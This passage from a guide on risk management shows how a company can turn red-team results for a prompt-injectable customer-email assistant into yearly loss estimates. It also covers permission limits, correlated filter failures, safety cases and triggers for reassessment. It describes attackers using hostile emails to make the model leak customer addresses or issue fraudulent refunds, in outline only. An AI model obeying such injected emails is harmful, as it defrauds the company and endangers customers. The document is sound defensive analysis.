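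The testers run 200 campaigns. In each, a tester who knows how the defences work has an hour and up to 20 emails to try to get something a stranger should not have, such as another customer's address or an undeserved refund. The tester can change tactics after every reply. At $150 an hour, the 200 campaigns cost $30,000.

Each campaign includes several attempts and whatever the attacker learns from them, so the company does not have to extrapolate from the success rate of a single email.

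Four of the 200 campaigns succeed, or 2%. Another 200 might produce one success or eight, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, here from about 0.55% to 5%. If the true rate were 0.55%, the company would see four or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 5%, the company would see four or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

The interval assumes that the campaigns are independent. Suppose 20 testers ran ten campaigns each, and all four successes came from the same person. The result would then be closer to one skilled tester out of 20 than to four independent successes in 200 campaigns. The 95% interval for the share of similar testers who could break the system runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The company should ask who succeeded and how, as well as how often.

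### Turn the test into a yearly loss

To estimate the yearly risk, the company also needs to estimate how many real attackers it will face. Suppose it expects 30 campaigns a year like those in the test, based on past refund fraud by phone and post. If each succeeds with probability p = 2%, independently of the others, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives about a 45% chance of at least one success in a year. The expected number of successes is 30 × 0.02, or 0.6 a year.

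The company estimates that each success would cost $200,000. This includes stolen refunds, an investigation, letters to affected customers and lost business. The expected loss is the average yearly cost if the same situation continued for a very long time:

expected loss = campaigns per year × p × loss per success

This gives 30 × 0.02 × $200,000, or $120,000 a year. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval:

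| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per campaign | 0.55% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 15% | 45% | 79% |
| Expected yearly loss at $200,000 per success | $33,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

Stating the risk in money helps managers compare it with other risks, such as warehouse fires. Draft NIST guidance encourages organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

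The interval covers only the uncertainty from running 200 campaigns instead of thousands. The forecast of 30 attackers is probably much less reliable than the test result. With three campaigns a year, the expected loss would be $12,000, and with 300 it would be $1.2 million. The company should run the calculation with several forecasts to see whether its decision changes.

### When nobody succeeds

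Suppose the company fixes the four weaknesses and hires new testers for another 200 campaigns, and none succeeds. Entering zero for p based on this result would make the expected loss zero, however much damage an attack could do.

But the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 30 campaigns would be 36%, and the expected loss would be about $90,000 a year. The second test shows an improvement, but not enough to establish that the assistant is safe to have these permissions.

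More testing would lower the upper bound, but slowly. To bring the yearly chance of a success below 5% with the same confidence, the company would need about 1,750 campaigns in a row without a success. At $150 each, they would cost more than $260,000, over twice the original expected yearly loss. Automated attackers could make testing much cheaper, but the result would depend on how well they represent human attackers.

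### Limit what a success is worth

The company can usually reduce the loss from a successful attack more cheaply than it can prove that attacks are rare. According to Biometric Update, NIST's October 2026 principles for managing agents' identities hold that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and recommend basing controls on how risky an agent's transactions are.

Suppose the company returns to the narrower design. The assistant sees only the sender's orders, and ordinary software limits refunds to $50. A successful attack might now cost $10,000, mostly for the investigation. If 2% of campaigns still succeed, the expected loss falls from $120,000 to $6,000 a year, but the chance of at least one success remains 45%.

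By comparison, keeping the original permissions and adding a filter that halved the success rate would still leave an expected loss of $60,000. That estimate would also depend on attackers not learning to get around the filter.

The limits would also cost $20,000 a year if employees had to handle 2,000 larger refunds at $10 each. They would save $114,000 at the best estimate and about $31,000 at the low end of the interval, so they are worth the cost in both cases. If only three attackers came each year, however, the limits would save about $11,000, which is less than they cost. The company would then need another reason to keep them, such as avoiding a rare disaster.

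A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If somebody posts a working method online, hundreds of people could each take $50 before the company notices. The company could add a daily limit of $500 on all refunds that the assistant issues, and send any further requests to employees. Even if the company took 30 days to discover the attack, stolen refunds would total at most $15,000. The company can calculate this maximum without predicting how many people will attack or how skilled they will be, but the calculation assumes that employees do not approve fraudulent refunds.

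After changing the permissions, the company should test the system again. The new software may have bugs, and employees with more refunds to check may approve some too quickly.

### How the estimate can fail

The calculation assumes that real attackers are about as good as the testers. Suppose 27 of the 30 campaigns each have a 2% chance of success, but the other three come from experts who succeed half the time. The chance of at least one success rises from 45% to 93%, and with the original permissions the expected loss rises from $120,000 to about $408,000. Both figures are above the high end of the earlier interval because the interval does not account for attackers the company did not test. To reduce this problem, the company can pay a few of the best testers it can find to spend much longer on the system, and report their results separately.

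Another mistake is to multiply the failure rates of separate defences. Suppose the filter misses 10% of hostile emails and the model obeys 20% of them. If the failures were independent, 2% would get past both. But an email that looks like an ordinary office notice may get past both for the same reason. If the model obeyed every hostile email that the filter missed, the rate would be 10%, five times as high.

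Testing the whole system shows whether defences fail together under the attacks the testers tried, but they can also fail together in other ways. A single outage might disable both the filter and the alarm that reports hostile mail. Employees may approve a refund because the filter did not flag the email, so their check adds less protection than it seems.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. Suppose the supplier updates the model halfway through the year and the success rate of attacks rises from 2% to 6%. The chance of at least one success that year would be about 71%. A quick retest might not reveal the change. In 50 campaigns, the company would expect one success at the old rate, but it would still see one or none about 19% of the time at the new rate.

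The average loss also doesn't show how large the worst losses could be. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the remaining 1% cost $10.1 million each, because the attacker copies the whole customer database. The average is still $200,000, so the expected loss is still $120,000 a year. But the company now has about a 0.6% chance each year, or about 6% over ten years, of losing $10.1 million, which would ruin it if it had only $5 million in reserve.

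Four successful test campaigns would probably not reveal this risk, since there is a 96% chance that all four would be of the cheaper kind. The company has to find it by examining what the permissions allow. It should also set a limit on its worst possible loss, based on what it could survive, in addition to its limit on the average loss.

The company's own losses are also an incomplete measure of harm. If a violent former partner obtains a customer's new address, the company may lose little or nothing while the customer is in serious danger. A company that counted only its own losses could decide this risk was acceptable.

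### Structured safety arguments

A company can also make a safety case instead of relying on one number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines this, following the UK Ministry of Defence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

The paper describes two kinds of safety case for the misuse of AI models. In an inability case, the developer argues that a model is not capable enough to help someone cause the harm. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, arguing instead that safeguards will keep the risk low.

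*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) sketches a control case, an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller, testable claims, drawing on threat modelling and expert review.

The appliance company could use the same method on a smaller scale. Its main claim might be that attacks on the assistant will not cost more than $50,000 in a year or expose more than one customer's data at a time. This depends on several smaller claims:

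- The assistant can only look up the sender's orders, draft replies and issue refunds of up to $50. A programmer can check this by reading the code and trying to make the assistant do something else.
- The software confirms who sent an email before it shows the assistant any orders. Testers can try to impersonate customers.
- No password that the assistant's software can reach opens the full customer database. A security specialist can search for such passwords.
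- Employees would notice a series of fraudulent refunds within a week and could switch off the assistant's refunds. The company can test this with an unannounced drill.

Writing the argument out shows where it is weak. The numerical estimate assumed that a successful attack would cost $10,000, which is reasonable only if the claim about passwords is true. If the claim is false, a thief could take every customer's records, and the estimate would be far too low. A manager who sees only "$6,000 a year" would not know that the figure depends on this claim.

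To make a safety case, the company must also consider how fast it can react. Clymer and colleagues assume one month for a developer to notice a rising risk and reduce it before it crosses the threshold, but they describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's own conservative estimate. The appliance company could measure its reaction time in the drill. If it took three weeks to notice the fraud and had claimed one, it would have to correct the claim or improve its monitoring.

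However, a clear argument can still be wrong. The people who write a safety case often want to deploy the system, and may overlook a claim that would undermine their conclusion, so an outsider should try to find flaws in the argument. An estimate of the loss can also help the company choose between a $30,000 filter and a $20,000 limit on refunds, which a safety case may not do.

The two methods work best together. The company can use the 200 campaigns as evidence for one claim in its safety case, and the rest of the case to check the assumptions behind its calculation. For a small assistant that can only issue limited refunds, a safety case of a few pages would probably be enough. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon needs a much more thorough one, since it cannot learn the failure rate by waiting for failures.

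### Accept, restrict or decline

David C offers a simpler test. If a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after the company has applied its defences, the system may not be a good use for a language model. The company does not need to forecast how many people will attack. It can assume that an attack eventually succeeds and ask whether it and its customers could tolerate the result.

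The company must still judge what is tolerable, because the rule does not define it. It should also compare the assistant with the best realistic way of doing the same work without it, since otherwise the rule can be too cautious. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, and a human team that loses $40,000 a year to them is not obviously better than an assistant that loses $6,000.

With the narrower permissions, the company could reasonably accept the assistant. An attack will probably succeed within a few years, but the company can afford the loss and repair most of the damage. It should record who accepted the risk and on what evidence, so that the decision is not left to whoever installed the software.

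The sales department's version needs restrictions, but the company can keep the project because the assistant can answer most questions without access to every customer's records. If a customer has an unusual problem, an employee can look up the other records.

Suppose the finance department also wants the assistant to update a supplier's bank details when the supplier writes in. The company pays its largest supplier $400,000 a month, so one fraudulent change could send that amount to a thief. Limiting the assistant's permissions can't solve this, because genuine and fraudulent changes require the same permission. An employee could confirm each change by phoning the supplier on a known number, but then the employee provides the security and the assistant only saves some typing. The company should not let the assistant make these changes itself.

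A company should decline a use if a single successful attack could cause harm that it or the people affected could not bear, and it cannot remove the dangerous permission without defeating the system's purpose. It should also decline if it could not notice an attack in time to limit the damage. A low attack success rate in tests does not justify ignoring these problems, since a real attacker may use methods the tests missed.

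Poor evidence about a system may justify waiting rather than rejecting it permanently. If a supplier will neither say how it tested a system nor let the company test it, the company could use the system only for low-risk work until it knows more. ETSI requires operators who choose a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other controls.

### When to assess the risk again

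The company should decide in advance what would make it reopen the assessment, because people tend to find reasons to keep a working system running. ETSI requires the threats to be reviewed again whenever someone adds or changes a setting. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. Suppliers should help by giving operators early access to the new version. Without that access, the company may discover a weakness only after its customers are using the updated model.

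The company should also reassess the risk when it gives the assistant new permissions. If the assistant could previously only draft replies and can now send them, the old estimate of the loss no longer applies, even if the model is unchanged. The company should do the same if researchers publish an attack on its base model or filter, or if an employee discovers a successful attack.

The company can also check its forecast against its logs. If it expects 30 campaigns a year, it should see an average of 2.5 a month. If the forecast was right and the campaigns were independent, the chance of eight or more in a given month would be less than 0.5%, so eight in a month would be a sensible trigger for a new assessment, even if none succeeded. A low count is less informative, because the company may be failing to recognise attacks.

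For these checks, the company needs records of what the assistant read, what it wrote and which tools it used. David C suggests logging may need to cover the model's full input and output. Those logs would contain customers' private messages, so the company also has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The company could name one manager who can turn off refunds without waiting for a meeting, and have them practise it. ETSI requires operators to test their incident and recovery plans, and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. For the appliance company, this means keeping the last version of the assistant that passed its tests, and enough trained employees to answer the mail while the assistant is off.
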